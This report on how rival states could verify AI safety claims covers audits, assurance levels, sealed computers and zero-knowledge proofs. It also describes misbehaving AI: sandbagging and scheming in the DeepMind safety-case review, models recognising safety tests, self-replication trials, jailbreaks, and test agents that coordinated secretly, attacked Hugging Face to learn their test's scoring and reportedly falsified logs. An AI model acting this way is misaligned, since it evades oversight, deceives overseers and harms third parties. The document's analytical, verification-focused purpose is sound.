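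Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in a company they audit and make them wait before moving to or from jobs there. They would also like to stop companies from paying their own auditors, since auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. These rules address commercial pressure, but a state can also threaten testers with prosecution or appeal to their patriotism, so a rival would probably trust only a team that included people it had chosen.

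### When a result expires

An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to cancel a finding. The rival would seldom have a valid finding if every small update cancelled it, but a state could make a dangerous change through a series of small updates if only major releases counted.

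New tools can matter as much as a new model. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code, and the model built tools for each game, including planners and search programs. An assurance that depends on a model lacking such tools would no longer hold once someone supplied them.

When METR assessed Codex-Max, it also projected how far OpenAI's models might progress. It estimated that their time horizon would be at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low to pose the dangers it was studying, but warned that a breakthrough could make the projection wrong. In June 2026, its standard estimate for Sol, on an updated set of tasks, was 11.3 hours. This estimate counts cheating as failure, and without that rule the result would exceed the projected maximum.

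### What a safety case adds

A safety case is an argument that connects individual test results to a conclusion about the whole system, including the other assumptions the conclusion depends on. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and the test results suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

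An invented example shows how such an argument can fail. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that severe harm requires both abilities, and 80% sure of each claim that the model lacks one of them. If the two claims are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is true, and about an 86% chance that the argument holds. But a model that deliberately underperformed would invalidate both sets of tests at once. If the claims are either both true or both false, the chance that the argument holds drops to 72%. If the rival is also only 60% sure that harm requires both abilities, it drops to 48%.

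Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found weaknesses at each of these points. Six reviewers worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They could not rule out that Gemini had deliberately underperformed. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that it lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

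The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both cases show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage without anyone hiding anything, though because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could get away with deliberate sabotage.

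The scope of the claim was also unclear. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It wasn't clear whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also needed to state what behaviour would invalidate it, because it relied on the model lacking certain abilities and Google was trying to improve some of them.

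The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could work only from what it had published. They praised the company for publishing the safety case and saw the case's gaps as typical of the field. A safety case includes specific premises that could be wrong, so it gives a rival state something to dispute, which a bare score of 0% does not. The rival's own experts can challenge a premise about stealth, for example, without seeing the model.

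### How much assurance would a distrustful state need?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They designed the levels for companies and emphasise that the cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months; auditors question the model and see some documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
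| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, test logs and staff | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice and hardware checks | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

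The best current audits of AI companies reach AAL-1, where auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. An AAL-2 audit would catch carelessness and selective reporting, but auditors at that level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

A state deciding whether to slow its own programme would need AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and think it may be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China. AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A government could undermine both assumptions by tampering with the monitoring equipment and pressuring every auditor within its borders.

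The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not feasible yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. The estimated costs are tiny for a government, so secrecy is likely to be the greater obstacle. AAL-4 would let several outside teams inspect a state's computing centres at short notice and interview its staff, making it about as intrusive as a strict arms control treaty.

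A warning may require less assurance than a claim that a particular secret model is safe. If a state warns that a common training method makes models evade control, its rival can repeat the experiment on its own models and has less need to inspect the first state's. The rival can't check the safety claim this way without access to the secret model.

Even at AAL-4, an audit mainly establishes what a developer did. Auditors might confirm that every test ran as the developer described, that no run is missing and that the tested model is the one in use. But they could not rule out a danger that nobody has thought to test for, or a flaw in the best available safety methods. If both states used those methods, they could both be wrong about the danger even if each proved that it had run its tests properly.

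## How can a state prove a safety result without exposing its secrets?

An audit strict enough to convince a hostile government would let foreign inspectors examine a state's computing centres and question its staff. The inspectors would also learn how the state trains its models, how many chips it has and where an attack would do the most damage. Access that proves good behaviour also exposes secrets and weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Governments have sometimes reduced this problem by agreeing on one narrow question and building equipment that reveals little beyond the answer. Researchers are now trying to do the same for AI.

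### When no level of access will do

Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control with a model in which one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. For a deal to hold, inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state is better off complying. But they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

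A simplified example shows how these requirements can clash. Suppose the inspected state would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 2 if caught. It has no expected gain from cheating if the chance of detection is at least 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Keeping the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting state. Breaking it is worth 2 plus four times the chance of detection, because the access that improves detection also helps an attacker. The inspecting state therefore keeps the deal as long as the chance of detection is no more than 75%. Both sides are satisfied if the level of access puts that chance between 60% and 75%.

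If the inspections expose more, so that breaking the deal is worth 2 plus six times the chance of detection, the upper limit falls to 50%. That is below the 60% needed to deter cheating, so no level of access works. Coe and Vaynman find that in such cases a deal is possible only if satellites and spies can catch cheating without the inspected state's help.

They also find that if inspections exposed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even when cheating could quickly bring a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would discover the cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so the deal would not weaken it militarily. This is less reassuring for AI, because a state that had paused its own research under the deal would have to respond from further behind.

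Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its shortage of war material, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A government with careless AI laboratories could refuse a safety inspection for a similar reason, even if it had broken no agreement.

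In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to detect cheating while exposing less, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The United States later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both governments knew that some violations might escape detection, but they signed the treaty in 1987.

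### Why AI is hard to inspect

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI the work of political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It matters how easily an outsider can distinguish the military uses from the civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

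AI computing centres fall between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, so they are fairly easy to find. But one centre may serve commercial products, permitted research and an intelligence agency at the same time. An inspector checking only the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in their failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union wanted the talks to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Inspections might have shown what each side's spacecraft were for, but they could also have exposed the satellites that both countries' armed forces depended on.

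*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states will accept more monitoring if they have "demonstrable control" over it, meaning proof that the equipment collects only the agreed information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The country below could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. However, an inspecting state may have to explain how its equipment works to prove what it collects, which could help the other side evade monitoring.

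Even harmless-looking data can reveal secrets in bulk. Daley points out that a series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A state that fears this will share less, giving its rival more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Better analysis can make an agreement harder to reach because it helps the rival to spy as well as to catch cheating.

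### Which subjects teach a rival least?

Bucknall and colleagues compare four subjects on which rival states could cooperate. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common way to report AI incidents. Verification is research into ways to check claims about AI. Evaluations are methods for testing models, and infrastructure includes shared software and computing power. The table gives their judgement of the risks.

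| Subject | Advances dangerous AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

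Sharing evaluations is riskier than sharing protocols, partly because a technique for drawing out a model's abilities may also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. A test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack may also contain expert knowledge about cyberattacks. A test for biased answers would reveal much less, but a good result on it would hardly persuade a rival to slow down. So the tests that matter most in a race are likely to be among the hardest to share.

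The low risk rating for verification covers only research into the methods. Verification looks safer because it concerns claims that a state has already decided to make, but using it to check a test of a secret model would still carry the risks of the test itself. A state could also hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and exploit that flaw later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. That should work better for software than for chips, which are much harder for outsiders to examine.

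### A sealed exchange, step by step

Suppose state A wants to show state B that A's newest model rarely goes beyond its instructions, and B has written a test for this. A won't hand over the model, and B won't reveal the questions because A could train the model to pass them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for a similar problem between AI companies and auditors. The table adapts its procedure to rival states.

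| Step | What it proves | What the states must trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register fingerprints of the model and the test | Nobody has changed either file since | The mathematics of the fingerprint | A registers a mild model that it doesn't use |
| Load both into a sealed computer | The sealed computer has loaded the registered files | The chip maker and the machine's host | Someone who has broken the chip copies the files or forges a result |
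| Run the test | This test ran on this model | The author of the test | B hides a question designed to extract a secret |
| Release only the agreed result | The published score is the one the test produced | The public record of results | A rehearses in private and registers only a model that passes |
| Check the model in use | The machines under inspection run the tested model | The monitors in the computing centre | A runs a different model elsewhere |

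The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of data calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 32 bytes, however large the file is. Changing a single number in the model almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A can therefore publish the hash without revealing the model. A would also have to register the model's tools, instructions and safety filters, since changing those can alter the model's behaviour without changing its hash.

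A plain hash doesn't hide something easy to guess. If A registered the hash of "yes" or "no", B could calculate both hashes and see which one matched. A can prevent this by adding a long random string to the answer before hashing it. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) compares this kind of commitment to a sealed envelope, which the receiver can't read and the sender can't change. But the commitment doesn't prove that A registered the correct answer.

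The sealed computer is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. When it starts, the chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it has loaded. Each state checks the signature, then encrypts its own file so that only the sealed program can open it.

This makes the chip maker very powerful. American companies design most of the leading chips of this kind, so the Chinese government might suspect that American spies had the secret keys. If the machine were in China, the United States might worry that Chinese engineers had opened the chip. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips.

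Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on chips from several makers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If two makes of chip each have an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, someone could forge matching results only if both were flawed, a 0.25% chance, but the model could leak if either was flawed, a 9.75% chance.

After the test, the program releases only a total score or a pass-or-fail result. A pass or fail contains one bit of information, while even a small model takes up billions of bits, so B can't copy the model through the result. However, even one bit could be valuable. If B secretly made the result depend on whether the model knew the name of a classified project, B would learn whether A had trained the model on secret files. As a compromise, both states could approve the test software, and A could read a random sample of the questions, which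 B would then replace.

The states also have to prevent A from reporting only its best result. A should register the model before B finishes writing the test, and the public record should list every run anyone starts, including those that fail. These steps don't make a poor test meaningful or prevent a model from behaving well only because it detects that it is being tested.

The last step is the hardest to transfer from companies to states. In the prototype, the sealed computer loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and each answer comes with a signed statement that a customer can check. But B is not a customer of A's secret model, so it would need a monitor inside A's computing centre that reported only whether the hashes matched.

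*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor a computing centre without relying on a chip that both sides trust. Equipment would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Inspectors could use these fingerprints as evidence when they later check whether the chips did the work their owner declared.

### Proving a statement without revealing why it is true

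A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so a run of correct answers convinces him that they differ.

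In nuclear disarmament, an inspector may need to confirm that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead without learning its secret design. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes two approaches. One is an information barrier, which removes the sensitive data from a measurement and might show the inspector only a green or red light. Both sides must then trust the electronics that handle the secret data. In the other approach, physicists have adapted zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics.

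In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for an inspector to check that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design. The inspector first needs a reference warhead that is certainly real, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. Beams of neutrons then pass through the reference and the object under inspection to detectors behind them. Before the test, the warhead's owner secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead brings every detector to the same total. If a real warhead adds 700 at one point and 400 at another, the owner starts those detectors at 300 and 600. Both finish at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that adds only 500 at the first point gives a total of 800 there.

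The owner could try to choose starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use for which object. A cheat then has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round and about a 0.1% chance over ten rounds. Researchers later tried the method on metal blocks rather than warheads.

With AI, a state would publish a commitment to its model, a sealed fingerprint like the one in the first step of the exchange. It would then prove mathematically that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question. The rival could check the proof on its own computers, without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker. Like the warhead comparison, though, the proof shows only that the model matches the reference. The rival would still need to know that the state had committed to the right model.

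*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) sets out what such a proof must guarantee. An honest prover should almost always be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and a dishonest one should have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Some claims also depend on an outside judgement or measurement, as in the paper's example of an AI-designed drug, whose properties a laboratory has to measure.

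Many safety tests require a judgement that a proof cannot provide. A proof could show that a model wrote a certain set of laboratory instructions, but an expert would have to read them to judge whether they were dangerous, which might spread dangerous knowledge. The states could instead have a second AI score the answers and include its calculations in the proof, but then both would have to trust its scores.

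### What the methods cost today

Schnabl and colleagues tested their sealed computer with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured how long an existing zero-knowledge system took to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proofs that a developer trained a model as claimed.

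| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed computer | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary AI chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one run | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it |
| Proof of training | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for a check on 512 tokens, and under half a second to verify |

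These are all research systems, and the models are small compared with the most capable ones. Some open-weight models already have about a trillion parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, committing to a model took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held for a trillion, the commitment alone would take about a day and a half. The work needed to make the proofs grew more slowly, by a factor of 8.3 for a model 104 times as large.

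The sealed computer was slow mainly because the prototype ran on ordinary processors instead of specialised AI chips. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on an AI chip. A long test such as METR's, which allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, would take about 200 days at the prototype's speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed AI chips to cut the cost multiple from 48 to as little as five. But when they wrote, the technology did not work across several chips at once, and the largest models need several.

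The model had to be compressed to fit into the sealed computer. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original on an AI chip. The sealed computer can prove that one version came from the other, but not that the two behave alike, so a rival would want the test to use the version the state actually runs.

Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust but are slow to make. At 388 seconds each, proofs for 300 short runs would take about 32 hours, and a long task in which a model uses tools would need far more computation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can work at once. Each layer's proof is only about 6.9 kilobytes, but that figure is for models no wider than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

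*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a faster alternative that checks a path through the model's calculations. Committing to the calculations takes about 6 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes about 12. However, each proof reveals the model's parameters along that path, which are a small part of the secret. The method would therefore suit a company dealing with customers better than a state dealing with a rival.

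For now, a state could use these methods to prove a simple result about a small model, but not how a leading model behaves over hours of work with tools. Sealed AI chips look like the quickest way to prove the latter, but they require the most trust in a manufacturer.

### Testing together

Rival states could start with joint testing, which needs little new technology. A team from each state could run the same tests on an open-weight model, so neither would reveal a secret system. If one team found that the model completed 20% of the tasks and the other found 55%, they could compare methods to learn why. Later, when one state reported a score of 20% for its own secret model, the other could better judge how far to trust that score.

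Friendly governments already test models together. Bucknall and colleagues note that the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. An international network of such institutes also ran a trial exercise using testing software that two members had developed. These governments had much less reason to fear sabotage than rivals would. A rival's experts could use access to an unreleased model to look for weaknesses or tamper with it, although Bucknall and colleagues think some of this would probably be detected.

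Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint technical work can come before a political agreement. The group spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too quickly for a project of that length, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that begin within each country or through unofficial contacts. These tests should measure what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

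A neutral body could instead test each state's secret models and tell the other only the agreed result. Coe and Vaynman write that such a third party would, in principle, remove the trade-off altogether. In practice, both states would have to believe that it would report bad results honestly and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. If the neutral body ran its tests on a sealed computer, its staff would never see the model or the questions, and the states would have to trust them with much less.

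### Could a secret project escape all this?

These methods apply only to the model a state chooses to present. A government could prove that one model was safe while building a more dangerous one in a hidden computing centre, and even a flawless proof about the first would not reveal the second.

Supporters of monitoring reply that a large AI project is hard to hide because it needs thousands of advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain, and a great deal of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides monitoring into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are not used to break the agreement, tracking new chips as they enter service, and finding existing chips that a state has failed to declare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects.

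A state could also hide forbidden work inside a computing centre that it has declared. Measuring the centre's electricity use is a limited check, because the state can choose a form of computing that uses less energy per calculation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the bound on how much covert work could go unnoticed falls about twentyfold, from 1.16 to 0.059, as inspectors add checks and make more assumptions. One check is to rerun the declared work on the inspectors' own machines to see how much energy it should use. According to the paper, no inspector can do this today.

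Imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. Suppose that satellites, chip records and spies each have an independent 30% chance of finding a hidden project in a given year. The chance that at least one finds it is about 66% within a year and 88% within two. In the earlier example, 60% was enough to deter cheating. But if a dangerous model takes six months to train and can then be copied anywhere, discovery in the second year is too late. Discovery can also take far longer, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

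Counting chips is a reasonable way to look for secret projects today, but it may become less reliable. Daley notes that better training methods could let a state build a dangerous model with fewer chips, and that the state could spread the work across several companies or countries. Some models also gain new abilities by using more computing power on each answer, without another large training run.

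Warnings about common training methods would still be useful if a rival had a secret project, because they apply to hidden models as well as declared ones. One state's proof that its public model is safe is much less useful to another, since the danger may lie in a model the other state doesn't know about.

Even with better technology, governments would still have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered three. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, and the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later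 that year did not ban underground tests, the kind for which they would have needed inspectors.

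## What AI safety evidence do the United States and China let each other see?

The United States and China have not announced any arrangement for testing each other's secret AI models. Most of what either government can learn about the safety of the other country's AI comes from companies and researchers, who publish mainly for customers, regulators and one another.

Leading American developers publish long reports on dangerous behaviour in their models but keep the weights of their best models secret. Chinese officials can therefore read a great deal about these models but check very little of it. Chinese developers usually publish less about such dangers, but they release the weights of many of their models, which American officials can test without asking permission.

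| Channel | Main audience | Who chooses what to show? | Can the other state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety reports | The public | The developer, above any legal minimum | Often, if the parameters are public; otherwise very little |
| Filings and incident reports | The developer's own government | The law sets the questions and the developer answers them | No |
| Government tests of foreign models | The testing state's own companies and public | The testing government | Partly; its companies have the models but may not have the questions |
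| Reports by third countries' institutes | The public and developers | The institute, within the access it gets | Partly |
| Expert dialogues | Other experts | The participants | Only published experiments |
| Official talks and alerts | The rival government | The sending government | Neither government has announced a way to do so |

### Reports to the public and to one's own government

American developers publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model. Several also publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards. Each developer largely decides which tests to run and how to present the results.

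A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The public doesn't see those summaries, although internal models may be the ones a rival most wants to know about.

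In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public generally has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration and submit a safety assessment. Official technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, most of which concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy rather than cyberattacks or loss of control. Under the guidance, companies should ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The administration publishes the names of registered services but not their assessments, so a foreign government can see that a model passed but not whether anyone tested it for the dangers a rival would fear.

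Some Chinese institutions do publish evidence about those dangers. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory compared leading models from both countries in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It found no model that had crossed its "red lines", beyond which it considered the risk intolerable. But it could not rule out that most had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. American researchers can repeat such tests on the open-weight models.

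### Tests of the other side's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models without their developers' help. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

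DeepSeek could not hide these results, because it had already released the models. But the American government chose the tests, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, so a Chinese reader might suspect that CAISI had picked tests on which American models do well. DeepSeek could try to reproduce the results if CAISI publishes enough about its questions and methods. A downloaded model runs without any filters its developer adds to its own service, so the figures may exaggerate how easily someone could misuse DeepSeek's app.

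Chinese testers have less access to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. A tester could use a foreign account, but the company can change the model or its filters between runs, and its most dangerous models may never go on sale.

Evidence about both countries' open-weight models avoids this difficulty. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an American model from Meta had copied itself to run independently in 50% of trials, and a Chinese model from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to copy themselves, so the experiment did not show that either would try without being told. But anyone could download both models and repeat the experiment, and the researchers had reported the danger in models from both countries.

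This kind of access may shrink. According to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that use sensitive training data and are capable of hacking. If the controls stopped developers from publishing the parameters of such models, CAISI would lose its easiest way to test the Chinese systems that probably worry it most.

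Institutes in other countries can supply some evidence that neither rival has selected. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release, and the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models could recognise safety tests. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, it mostly pools results without naming models, so China cannot use it to judge a particular American system. The institute also depends on developers for early access, and the Chinese government may doubt the independence of a close American ally.

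### The Hugging Face break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of agents from one of its cybersecurity tests had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day as reports by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

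A foreign government can be most confident that the break-in happened, because the victim reported it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers. OpenAI's admission of responsibility is also credible, since it damaged the company's reputation for safety. A company that wanted to advertise its agents' power might exaggerate how well they worked together, but it would have little reason to invent an attack on someone else's systems.

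The numbers are harder to check. METR's involvement makes them more believable than OpenAI's word alone, but how much more depends on whether METR or OpenAI chose the records METR examined. The records may also be unreliable. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face's server records could confirm parts of the attack, but not what the agents had written to one another on the message board.

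Chinese researchers could instead run a similar test on several hundred of their own agents to see whether the agents found a way to communicate and break out. If the agents didn't, differences in the models or the set-up might explain the result, so the American account could still be true.

The reports were also evidence of capability, because they showed that American AI agents can coordinate an attack on a major technology company. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Pausing sets a company back in a race, so a real pause would be good evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously. But a foreign government can't easily tell whether a company has paused its training.

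### What embedded evaluators could add

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, a measure Fudenberg and Koh suggest. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The pledges could help the public and the American government learn about unreleased models. Chinese officials would still see only what the evaluators and companies agreed to publish.

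The official could at least notice if the company expelled the evaluators, especially if the evaluators published a short statement each month confirming that they still had all the access the company had promised.

However, a government could order the company to end the evaluators' access, or forbid them to explain why a statement was missing. The evaluators might also have no access to a version of the model that an intelligence agency had modified on its own computers. And a Chinese government that suspected American companies of working with American spies would be unlikely to trust evaluators those companies had chosen. Adding an evaluator from a third country, with a right to announce any loss of access, would partly address this objection, but the company would then have to trust a foreigner with its secrets.

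### Expert and official dialogues

Experts from the two countries have agreed on the dangers of AI more easily than their governments have. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such statements show that prominent people on both sides take the danger seriously, but they do not show whether a particular model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel includes experts nominated by many governments, similarly gives officials a common summary of research that is already public.

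American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. No second round followed under President Biden. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks.

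American and Chinese economic officials met in New York before the next summit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called an exchange during that month's trade talks the first AI dialogue.

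The United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents when Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American announcement, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one. The table compares the two accounts, using the official wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It also includes what each side reported after the leaders met again in November.

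| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Both sides agreed to set one up | The same |
| Leaders' meeting on 19 November | They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

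The names differ because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but the Chinese government kept its own term.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would share methods, as with the earlier nuclear locks, and neither side would have to reveal how its own models had performed. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two sides go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments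 required the same tests, each could at least ask whether the other's companies had run them.

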